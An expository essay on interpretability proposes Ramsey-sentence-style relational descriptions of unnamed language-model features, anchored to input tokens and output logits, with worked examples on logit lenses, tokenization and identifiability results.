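# Token embeddings and unembeddings as the observational anchor for relational feature descriptions

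## Describing a feature without a name by its relations to tokens

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (units from a fixed list, often a word or part of a word) and scores every token on that list as a possible next one. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside the network between the reading and the scoring. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. To narrow the gap, researchers split the model's internal activity into features, which are units of description that are active on some inputs and inactive on others. They then usually look at the texts that activate a feature and name what those texts share.

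Often no name fits a feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how an 18-layer model at the AI company Anthropic completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One feature that responds to the athlete's name responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. No sensible phrase covers both, but the researchers had reason to keep the feature in their account of how the model reaches its answer.

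Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how well people recognize features without a verbal description. For each of 56 features from a 135-million-parameter model, readers saw five short texts at a time, four on which the feature fires and one on which it does not, and had to pick the odd one out. They averaged 65% accuracy, against 20% for guessing, and scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The readers were the researchers themselves and the model is small, so the proportions may not carry over to larger systems. The result shows that people can recognize some features without being given a name, not that those features lack one. Paulo and Belrose also report mostly negative results from an earlier attempt to run a model on feature activations predicted from verbal explanations, which were too imprecise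 to substitute for the features.

Other features are hard to name because they fire so widely. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of all tokens serve real functions, such as tracking position in the text. Natural language autoencoders can now produce verbal descriptions automatically, by turning a model's internal activity into text and then rebuilding the activity from that text. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a successful rebuild shows only that the text held enough information, so the text could still be wrong about what the activity does.

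A relational description instead leaves the feature unnamed and states what it connects to: the tokens that activate it, the features that feed into it or follow it, and the next-token scores it raises or lowers. If a neighboring feature is also unnamed, the description also covers that feature's neighbors, and so on until it reaches tokens or scores that anyone can check. In 1929 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey treated the unobservable quantities of science in much the same way, and his construction makes the idea precise.

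### From a token to a score

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation step by step. The steps are easiest to follow for a single token, such as "Jordan" in the sentence about basketball.

The model stores a matrix W_E with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "Jordan" is that token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At the token's position, the embedding starts the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

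Each layer then makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head working at position i gives every position j up to and including i a weight a_ij, and adds

Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV

to the stream at i, where x_j is the residual stream at position j and W_OV is a matrix that the head learned in training. At "Jordan", a head can bring in information from "Michael". The layer's second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It computes g(x W_in) W_out: it multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function g, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the stream's dimensions. The numbers that come out of g are the activations of the layer's neurons.

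After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position, here the word "of", by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the Anthropic example, "basketball" had a probability of 65%.

Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and so are the logits:

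logits = x W_U + Σ (attention outputs) W_U + Σ (MLP outputs) W_U

where x is the embedding at the final position. A researcher can therefore read off how much each component contributed directly to the logit for "basketball". (Transformers also rescale the stream before each block, and the sum is exact only if one treats the scale as a constant.) The same additivity links components to each other. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one and get a virtual weight, which measures how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers in between.

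### Features and dictionaries

The word "feature" has no settled meaning in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a trained dictionary, and a node in a circuit. It finds the dictionary sense dominant. Ferrando and colleagues define features as representing "human-interpretable input properties", which makes a feature without a name close to a contradiction. The dictionary sense is more useful here because it does not require a feature to be interpretable.

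Researchers adopted dictionaries because a single neuron usually fires in many unrelated contexts, which makes it a poor unit of analysis. The common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap. A dictionary is a trained tool that rewrites this overlapping activity as a few active features. The best known kind is the sparse autoencoder. *Position* (2025), a paper on using these tools to discover unknowns, describes an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. In the sparse version, the code can have more entries than the input has dimensions, but only a few can be nonzero at once.

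Each entry in the code is a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature fires. The dictionary takes the dot product of this vector with the model's activity and, in a common version, sets the result to zero if it falls below a threshold. The decoder vector is what the feature contributes when it fires. The reconstruction is the sum of the decoder vectors of all active features, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimizes the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original activity while keeping the number of active features low.

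A transcoder works the same way, except that it takes the input to an MLP and reproduces the MLP's output. Its features can replace the MLP, which lets a researcher compute how strongly one feature drives another. Ameisen and colleagues trained a version whose features can write to all later layers. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one token.

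Training produces a pair of vectors for each feature but no name. People name the features afterwards, with uneven success. Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features that fire on specific tokens, which are common in early layers, and features that promote specific next tokens, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers took more work, and for those the researchers also looked at which other features they connect to. Researchers therefore already use a feature's relations as evidence for its label, and a relational description reports those relations without the label.

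A purely relational description of a feature gives up any claim about what the feature represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that explaining a network by its features normally means treating them as representations, internal parts whose function is to carry information about things outside the system. A relational description can still use the two-sided test in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which counts a feature as human-interpretable if it fires reliably on a human concept in the input and if manipulating it changes that concept in the output. If the concept is replaced with particular tokens in the input and particular logits in the output, the test also applies to a feature that matches no concept.

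### Ramsey's construction

Philosophers of science distinguish observation terms, which people can understand and check without relying on a given theory, from theoretical terms, whose meaning depends on their place in that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) cites force as a standard example of a theoretical term, because every method of measuring a force relies on some law of mechanics, whereas one can measure a distance without any such law.

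Write the whole theory as a single statement

TC(n₁, …, nₖ, t₁, …, tₙ)

in which n₁ to nₖ are the observation terms and t₁ to tₙ the theoretical ones. Now replace each theoretical term with a variable and put "there exist" in front:

∃X₁ … ∃Xₙ TC(n₁, …, nₖ, X₁, …, Xₙ)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. For a body on a spring, Newton's second law gives force = mass × acceleration, and Hooke's law gives force = −stiffness × displacement. If we count acceleration and displacement as observation terms, and force, mass and stiffness as theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence is "There exist a quantity X and positive constants Y and Z such that, at every moment, X = Y × acceleration and X = −Z × displacement." It contains none of the theoretical terms, but it still implies that the acceleration always points back toward the rest position and doubles when the displacement doubles, which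 an experimenter can check.

In general, a theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same observational consequences. Whatever follows from the Ramsey sentence also follows from the theory, because if force, mass and stiffness satisfy the two equations, then something does. Conversely, suppose an observation sentence follows from the theory. Its derivation uses nothing about force, mass and stiffness except the axioms, and the sentence mentions none of them, so the same derivation works for any X, Y and Z that satisfy the axioms.

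Ramsey (1929), in *Theories*, compared the individual statements of a theory to sentences in a story that opens "Once upon a time". "The wolf was hungry" is neither true nor false on its own, because it depends on an opening that introduced a wolf. Similarly, any further statement about force belongs under the original "there exist", and its meaning is how adding it changes what the whole theory implies about observations. Ramsey remarked that one can reason about characters in a story as well as about real people, provided one does not mix two stories. "There is an X that is always positive" and "there is an X that is never positive" can both be true, but the two conditions contradict each other if they apply to the same X.

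Ramsey showed that in a finite system, a term such as "force" can always be defined explicitly through observations, without variables, by going through every possible set of observed facts and stipulating what the term means in each. He objected that such definitions are complicated and arbitrary, and that they cannot accommodate later additions to the theory. In his example, a place is sometimes blue and sometimes red, according to a law that nobody has yet discovered. An explicit definition has to stipulate a color for the times when nobody is looking, perhaps red. If someone later finds that the color follows a cycle, the new law conflicts with the definition, and the meaning of the whole theory has to change. If the theory instead uses variables introduced by "there exist", the new law can be added as another clause.

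Rudolf Carnap later paired the Ramsey sentence with the conditional that if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the theory in its original wording. This conditional, now called the Carnap sentence, has no observational consequences beyond logical truths. It attaches the theory's original terms, such as "force", to something that fills their roles.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) set a stricter condition than Carnap did. A theoretical term names the one thing that fills its role, and it names nothing if nothing fills the role or several things do. Unlike Carnap, Lewis did not require the remaining vocabulary to be observational, and allowed any term that people understood before the theory was introduced.

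The description of a theoretical term's role usually mentions other theoretical terms, which looks circular. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (Butterfield and Gomes, 2020) gives an example from the philosophy of mind. Believing that it is raining disposes a person to take an umbrella only if the person also wants to stay dry, so describing the belief's role requires mentioning a desire. Lewis's method avoids the circle by specifying all the terms together, each by its place in a pattern fixed by vocabulary we already understand. Nameless features raise the same worry, since the description of one mentions others, and specifying them together answers it in the same way.

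### Matching the two vocabularies

The two halves line up as follows.

| In Ramsey's account | In the description of a feature |
|---|---|
| Observation terms | Input tokens and output logits |
| Theoretical terms | Names that people might give to features |
| Variables | Features without their names |
| Axioms | Measured connections among tokens, features and logits |
| Observational consequences | Predictions about which tokens raise or lower which logits |

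Ramsey called the statements that connect observation terms to theoretical ones a "dictionary", which is unrelated to the trained dictionaries that produce features.

In what follows, a link is one direct connection between two items, a chain is a series of links that reaches a token or a logit, and the token or logit at which it stops is an endpoint. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of a link on a given prompt by multiplying the activation of the source feature by the weight that connects it to its target. In the Michael Jordan case they found a path from features for the athlete to features for basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". With one variable for each group of features and the labels gone, it reads:

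There are features X and Y such that X is active on "Michael Jordan", X raises Y, and Y raises the logit for "basketball" and lowers the logit for "football".

The name of the feature that also responds to "synergy" has to be broadened or abandoned, whereas the relational description only needs another clause, "and X is more active on 'synergy'", under the same "there exist". Ramsey's objection to explicit definition also applies here. Defining X by listing every text on which it fires would take a list that is endless in practice and stipulates an answer for every text nobody has tried. His warning about mixing stories applies too, because if one link comes from one dictionary and the next from another, the X in the first may not be the same feature as the X in the second.

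*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the network itself as the theory, whereas in the table above the theory is the researcher's description of the network. The paper argues that the network's success at prediction would be a miracle if its representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. Tokens meet Lewis's weaker condition whether or not they count as observable, because people could identify a token and read off a logit before anyone had trained a dictionary.

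The match is only an analogy, and it fails most clearly because researchers can access features directly. Ramsey's method suits things that can be reached only through the theory. A feature's activation is a number in a computer's memory, and a researcher can read it, or set it to zero or reverse it and watch how the logits change. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the basketball features, the logit for "basketball" changed a great deal. So the claim that something fills the role, which is the substantive claim in physics, is often trivial here because the researcher started from a feature and wrote the description to fit it.

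Easy access also lets us deduce identities, which Butterfield and Gomes regard as the main strength of Lewis's approach. In their stock example, we know from everyday psychology that pain occupies a certain role, and we learn independently from neurophysiology that the firing of certain nerve fibers occupies that role. It follows that pain is the firing of those fibers. A feature likewise has two independent specifications, its links and its pair of vectors. If only one feature in the dictionary has the links in the description, we can deduce which vectors the description refers to, and then check.

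Axioms also differ from links in that they hold exactly and everywhere, while links are measured with an imperfect tool. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest dictionary for the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the result agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. The test was hard because they had left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence. Even so, a description built from such features partly describes the substitute rather than the original model. Lewis allowed for something similar in science, suggesting that if nothing satisfies a theory exactly, its terms might name whatever comes nearest, provided it comes near enough.

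Whether a description comes near enough depends on what people want from it. It may not single out one feature. In the spring example, doubling X, Y and Z together keeps both equations true, so under Lewis's rule the "force" of that small theory names nothing. Similarly, a dictionary of millions of features may well contain several that share the same few links. The description may also become less reliable farther from the endpoints. A feature one link away from a token is easy to check against text, but in the middle of a deep network a chain passes through many other unnamed features before it reaches anything a person can read, and each link adds error.

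## Choosing the endpoints: what can be observed in tokens and logits

People need to be able to check the endpoints of a relational description without relying on the description. Philosophers disagree about what makes a term observational, but tokens and logits do well under each of the main criteria, and features do worse.

### Criteria for an observation term

Tokens and logits meet Lewis's condition, since people understood both before anyone trained a dictionary. The philosopher Joseph Sneed instead defined theoretical terms by how we measure them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his definition, a term is theoretical with respect to a theory if every method of finding out what the term applies to relies on one of the theory's axioms. A method relies on an axiom if we would no longer be justified in using the method once we learned that the axiom was false.

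Here the theory is a researcher's set of claims about features and their links. The researcher can find which token is at a given position by running the text through the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and can find a logit by running the model and reading off a number. Both methods would remain sound if every claim about features were false. A feature's activation fails the test because the researcher can determine it only by applying a trained dictionary. If the dictionary divided up the model's activity wrongly, it would still give a number, but we would have no reason to think the number measured anything in the model. If we defined "activation" as whatever number the dictionary gives, the term would pass, but it would describe the dictionary and not the model.

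A second dictionary would not help much, because it usually relies on the same assumption as the first, that the model's activity is a sum of a few active features. Similarly, physicists can measure mass through collisions without using the laws of force, but Sneed's followers still classed mass as a theoretical term of particle mechanics, because the theory of collisions appeared to reduce to particle mechanics.

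Carnap doubted that a sharp line separates the observable from the unobservable. Philosophers, he noted, call something observable if the senses perceive it without instruments or inference, while physicists include anything they can measure fairly simply, such as temperature. He saw a continuum on which people choose where to draw the line. A token on a screen is close to the philosopher's end. A logit is more like a temperature, since reading it takes a computer with access to the model's scores. A feature's activation is farther along, because the instrument used to read it was itself trained and could have come out differently. Critics of the distinction objected that new instruments keep making more things observable, as the cloud chamber did for electrons. Better dictionaries might do the same for features, but at present tokens and logits are the more cautious endpoints.

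### Logits or differences between them

A single logit contains something that has no effect on what the model predicts. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens:

| | "basketball" | "football" | "tennis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logits plus 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Probabilities in both cases | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each result and the sum by e¹⁰, so the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so probabilities of 66.5% and 24.5% give a difference of ln(66.5/24.5) ≈ 1.

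A researcher with the model's weights can read the raw logits, but their overall level is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding shifts all the logits on a given text by the same amount and changes no prediction. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore assume that the unembeddings average to zero, so that the logits do too. Another solution is to subtract one chosen token's logit from all the others.

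The description "Y raises the logit for 'basketball'" is incomplete, since Y might raise every logit equally, which would leave the output probabilities unchanged. It needs a comparison, such as "relative to 'football'" or "relative to the average token", and the choice of comparison changes what is being described. Comparing "basketball" with "football" describes Y's effect on which sport the model will name, while comparing it with "the" mostly describes Y's effect on whether the model is about to name a sport at all.

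### The next token or the whole answer

People usually care about a model's whole answer, which takes many steps to produce. At each step, the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, emphasize that each draw constrains the later ones, so the same question can get inconsistent answers at different times. The amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, so at a temperature of 0.5, a difference of 1 between two logits becomes 2.

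Next-token logits are better endpoints than a sampled answer because they are computed before any random draw and, apart from rounding, are the same every time the model reads the same text. If the behavior of interest takes several tokens, a researcher can choose one answer in advance and add up the log probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, each given the text before it. The total involves no sampling, but it covers only one wording of the answer.

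### Tokens or words

Many words are not single tokens, although words would be easier to read than tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. Common words become one token and rarer ones stay in pieces. For example, "unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reassemble words that have been split into several tokens. They took words that are single tokens for Llama2-7B, such as "cats", and fed them in as fragments, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last fragment with the embeddings of all tokens. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the whole word more than 80% of the time. Words that have no token of their own have no such embedding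 to compare against, so the researchers copied the vector at the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

So the model seems to build many words from their tokens in its early and middle layers, and may never build some of them. A description that used "unhappiness" as an endpoint would assume that the model had built the word, and would leave out how. It is safer to use the token sequence "un", "h", "appiness" as the endpoint and treat the reassembled word as a variable, like the features.

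Naming the tokens also avoids ambiguity, because the same text can be split in many ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the text's length, although the tokenizer always produces the same one. The paper finds that models are robust to unusual splits, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this robustness depends on the language. A link measured on the standard split may therefore not hold on another.

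Comparing two models is harder because they may split the same text into different tokens. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that their token probabilities are then not directly comparable. The comparison has to use probabilities of text instead, and the probability of a piece of text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

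### Position

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, and the tokens themselves don't encode their order. Greco (2026), in *Emergence of the Transformer Architecture as the Score of Entropic Laws*, describes the simplest form of attention, where every token attends to all the others, as operating on an unordered collection of tokens. Shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Transformers therefore get word order from another source, usually a positional encoding that the model combines with the token vectors or uses when computing attention.

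An input endpoint should therefore be a token at a position, such as "'Michael' immediately before 'Jordan'". The endpoint is still observable, because anyone can count positions. Including position also provides an input endpoint for features that track position in the text, which would otherwise have none because they respond to no particular token.

### One matrix or two

Some models learn separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Others tie them, using one matrix for both (W_U is W_E with rows and columns swapped), which saves parameters. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 tie their matrices, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B do not.

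*Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that a token's embedding and unembedding are largely orthogonal in models with separate matrices for the two. "Basketball" as an input token and "basketball" as a possible output token are therefore different endpoints, and a description has to specify which one it refers to.

Tying the matrices biases the shared matrix toward the output space. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They fitted the best linear map between the matrices, then measured how well each token's vectors lined up (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The tied matrix scored 0.72 against the untied model's unembeddings and 0.53 against its embeddings. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but a comparison of two other models gave the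 same ordering (0.64 and 0.51). The researchers attribute the bias to early training, when the output side contributes much larger corrections to the shared matrix. When they scaled up the corrections from the input side, the bias shrank.

Whether a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices matters when researchers compare a feature's vectors with those of tokens. In a tied model, a feature's vector may resemble the vector for "basketball" because the feature detects the word or because it promotes the word as an output, and we can't determine which from the resemblance alone. With separate matrices, researchers can choose the one that fits their purpose. Kaplan and colleagues compared the residual stream with the embeddings rather than the usual unembeddings because they were looking for the word the model had just read, not its next prediction.

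### Tokens that make poor endpoints

Some tokens are easy to identify but tell us little about the model, because they rarely appeared in its training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text, so a string that is common in that collection can get its own token even if it is rare in the training data. Such tokens, often called glitch tokens, can make a model produce garbled text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

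Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens from the weights. If the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, the embedding of a token that doesn't occur in the training text stays near its small starting value or shrinks toward zero, so an unusually short embedding suggests that the token is under-trained. If the matrices are tied, the method looks for tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens. Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

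The researchers typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. The number depends on how well the tokenizer matches the training data. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but the researchers confirmed 67 tokens in the first and 200 in the second, whose training data was probably less like the tokenizer's. Pythia 6.7B, whose tokenizer came from the same data as the model, had only 14. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds under-trained tokens in three later coding models, and in one of them 44% of these tokens came from variable names in programs.

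A link between a feature and an under-trained token's embedding mostly reflects the embedding's random initialization. The unembeddings of these tokens share a direction, which lets the model give them all very low logits at once. A feature that writes along this direction can therefore appear to act on hundreds of unrelated tokens.

Other tokens fail for simpler reasons. Some stand for only part of a character, so nobody can read them as text. Others are unreachable, because the tokenizer never produces them from text. Researchers can screen for both kinds before choosing endpoints.

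### What the outputs determine about the inside

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that a model's output probabilities on every possible text determine much about its last internal vector. Their proof uses only differences between logits.

Let f(x) be the final vector for a text x, with d dimensions, and g(y) the unembedding of token y, so that the logit for y is the dot product f(x)·g(y). Let a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, give the same probabilities on every text. Since equal probabilities mean equal logit differences, for any two tokens a and b,

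f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b))

Now choose d pairs of tokens, and make the d difference vectors the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

and A is the same for every text. The two models' final vectors therefore differ only by an invertible linear map.

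The proof requires the models to have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions, d. The differences between unembeddings must also span the whole space, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. This diversity condition is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. The linear match then holds only in the part of the space that affects logit differences. Outside that part, the vectors of two models with identical outputs can differ without limit.

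Even the full theorem does not determine lengths and angles. If f(x) is (1, 1) and the difference between two unembeddings is (3, 1), the logit difference is 4. If we double the first coordinate of every final vector and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding, these become (2, 1) and (1.5, 1), and the logit difference is still 4. Every prediction stays the same, but the angles between final vectors change. The scale of force in the spring example is undetermined in the same way.

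The theorem also assumes that the two models' outputs match exactly, which almost never happens. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure, but whose final vectors are far from any linear match. This can happen because the divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely tokens. The difference between probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion barely affects it, though the corresponding logits differ by almost 7. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues proved that closeness in logits guarantees approximately matching final vectors. They also bounded how far apart the logits can be when the probabilities are close, but the bound is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 tokens, it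 allows the squared distance between logits to be more than 20 million times the divergence. This is another reason to record logit differences as endpoints and not just probabilities.

None of these results covers the inner layers, where most unnamed features are. Roeder and colleagues note that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Two models could also reach the same final vectors by different steps. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, proved a weaker result for inner layers. If the outputs are identifiable, and if the later layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the inner vectors of two trained models match up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error proportional to √(2L +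 L²). The error is zero if the later layers preserve distances exactly. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test, and their experiment on language models checked only the linear match that the earlier theorem predicts.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts almost surely produce different internal vectors, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output probabilities. The identity of the input tokens is therefore recoverable in principle at every stage, but these results do not show which features carry that information. To describe the features between input and output, researchers also need to measure the links that connect them.

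### Whether tokens need to mean anything

One objection is that tokens cannot anchor a description because they have no meaning in a model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an expression has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. A person who says "a bat is stuck in the window" means either the animal or the piece of sports equipment, depending on what they intend. A model has a single embedding for "bat" in both cases. Tokenizers also merge characters by frequency, not meaning, so many tokens are not meaningful units of language.

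The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen dispute the conclusion. They argue that a model's inputs are words with a history of use, and that this history is enough to determine what the words refer to. For example, a student whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence can still refer to him by repeating the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When that person calls the aardvark "Napoleon", the name does not refer to the emperor.

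A relational description does not depend on whether tokens mean anything when a model produces them, because it mentions tokens without using them to say anything. Either way, a researcher can understand and check the observation statement "the token 'bat' is at position 2". Similarly, people can read a thermometer even though the height of the mercury has no meaning of its own. It even helps that tokenization doesn't depend on meaning, because every token has a unique number and nobody has to interpret the text to identify it.

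These endpoints limit what we can describe. We can report that a feature is active on "bat" after "cave" and "wings" but not after "cricket", and that it raises the logit for "flew" relative to "swung". We cannot conclude from this that the feature represents flying mammals.

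## Describing features one step from the input or the output

The shortest chains have a single link, from an input token to a feature or from a feature to an output logit. A researcher can compute both kinds from the weights, without running the model on any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) sets out the two calculations for a dictionary trained on the residual stream.

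### Two multiplications

The input-side description ranks tokens by the dot product of each token's embedding with the feature's encoder vector. A high score means that the token's embedding pushes the feature toward firing. The output-side description ranks tokens by the dot product of each token's unembedding with the feature's decoder vector. The feature raises the logits of the tokens at the top of this list and lowers the logits of those at the bottom.

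Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of four tokens. One of its features has the encoder vector (1, 0.5) and the decoder vector (0.4, 0.4), and fires when its input exceeds 1.

| Token | Embedding | Input score | Unembedding | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cave" | (2, 1) | 2.5 | (0, 1) | 0.4 |
| "cricket" | (−1, 2) | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| "flew" | (1, −1) | 0.5 | (1, 2) | 1.2 |
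| "swung" | (−2, −1) | −2.5 | (−2, −2) | −1.6 |

For "cave", the input score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. No other token exceeds the threshold, so only "cave" activates the feature by itself. The feature then adds 2.5 × (0.4, 0.4) = (1, 1) to the stream, which raises the logit for "flew" by 3 and lowers the logit for "swung" by 4. The unembeddings average to zero, so these changes are relative to the average token. The description is that there is a feature X such that "cave" activates X, and X raises the logit for "flew" relative to "swung".

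In a real model, other components also write to the stream, but they only add to it, so both scores still have a definite meaning. The input score is the embedding's contribution to the encoder's input, and the output score is the feature's direct effect on the logits per unit of activation, apart from normalization. Neither score includes the effects of intermediate layers. If a later MLP responds to X by promoting "cricket", the output score of 0 for "cricket" is still correct as a direct effect but wrong as a prediction of the model's output.

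### The final normalization

Before the unembedding, most current models divide the stream by its root mean square and multiply each coordinate by a learned number. (Some also subtract the mean.) The division scales all of a feature's output scores equally, so it doesn't change their order, but the learned numbers can. If they are 1 and 0.25 in the toy model, the decoder vector acts like (0.4, 0.1), and "cricket" (0.3) overtakes "cave" (0.1). A researcher can avoid ranking the tokens incorrectly by multiplying the learned numbers into the unembedding first.

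The size of the effect is harder to get right, because the root mean square depends on everything else in the stream. If the learned numbers are set back to 1 and the rest of the stream is (4, 4), the root mean square without the feature is 4, so the model unembeds (1, 1). Adding the feature's contribution makes the stream (5, 5), which also normalizes to (1, 1), so the logits do not change. If the rest of the stream is (4, −4) instead, the same contribution moves the logit for "flew" from 1 below the logit for "swung" to 0.73 above it. In a model with thousands of dimensions, one feature is usually a much smaller part of the stream, so the distortion is usually smaller too.

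Liu and Deng normalize the decoder vector as if it were the whole residual stream, which they acknowledge is an approximation. For a similar step, the normalization before an attention layer, they found that scores with and without it ranked features in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.90. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) omits normalization when projecting weights, because the projection worked well without it, but keeps it for the residual stream. Any of these choices will do for a ranked list, but measuring how far a feature moves a logit on a given text requires the normalization scale from that text.

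### From the logit lens to fitted lenses

Reading a decoder vector through the unembedding is an application of the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for the residual stream as a whole. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) W_U

where h is the residual stream after some layer. The model's actual output is Norm(h + everything later layers add) W_U, so the lens treats the later additions as zero. In GPT-2, the predictions read this way approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer.

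The lens gives sensible words only if inner layers use the same coordinates as the output. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Each layer could rotate the information it receives. If later layers compensated for the rotation, the model would work just as well, but the lens would show nonsense. The main reason to expect shared coordinates is that layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so whatever a layer does not change keeps the same coordinates.

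Dar and colleagues extended the assumption from the stream to the weights. Each neuron in an MLP has an incoming vector, which determines what activates it, and an outgoing vector, which it adds to the stream. They multiplied the incoming vector by the token embeddings to find which tokens it responds to, and the outgoing vector by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. This gave two ranked lists of tokens for each neuron. In GPT-2 medium they found neurons whose two lists concern the same topic, such as months or organs of the body. They drew these examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose lists shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, so they do not show what a typical neuron looks like. They also converted attention matrices into tables that score pairs of tokens.

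Their comparisons between models are better evidence. When they projected the weights of two separately trained BERT models into token space, each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection, the matching looked random. They also passed the internal states of one GPT-2 model through token space into a smaller one trained to classify film reviews. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the rest did no better than guessing. Token space therefore seems to give different models shared but incomplete coordinates.

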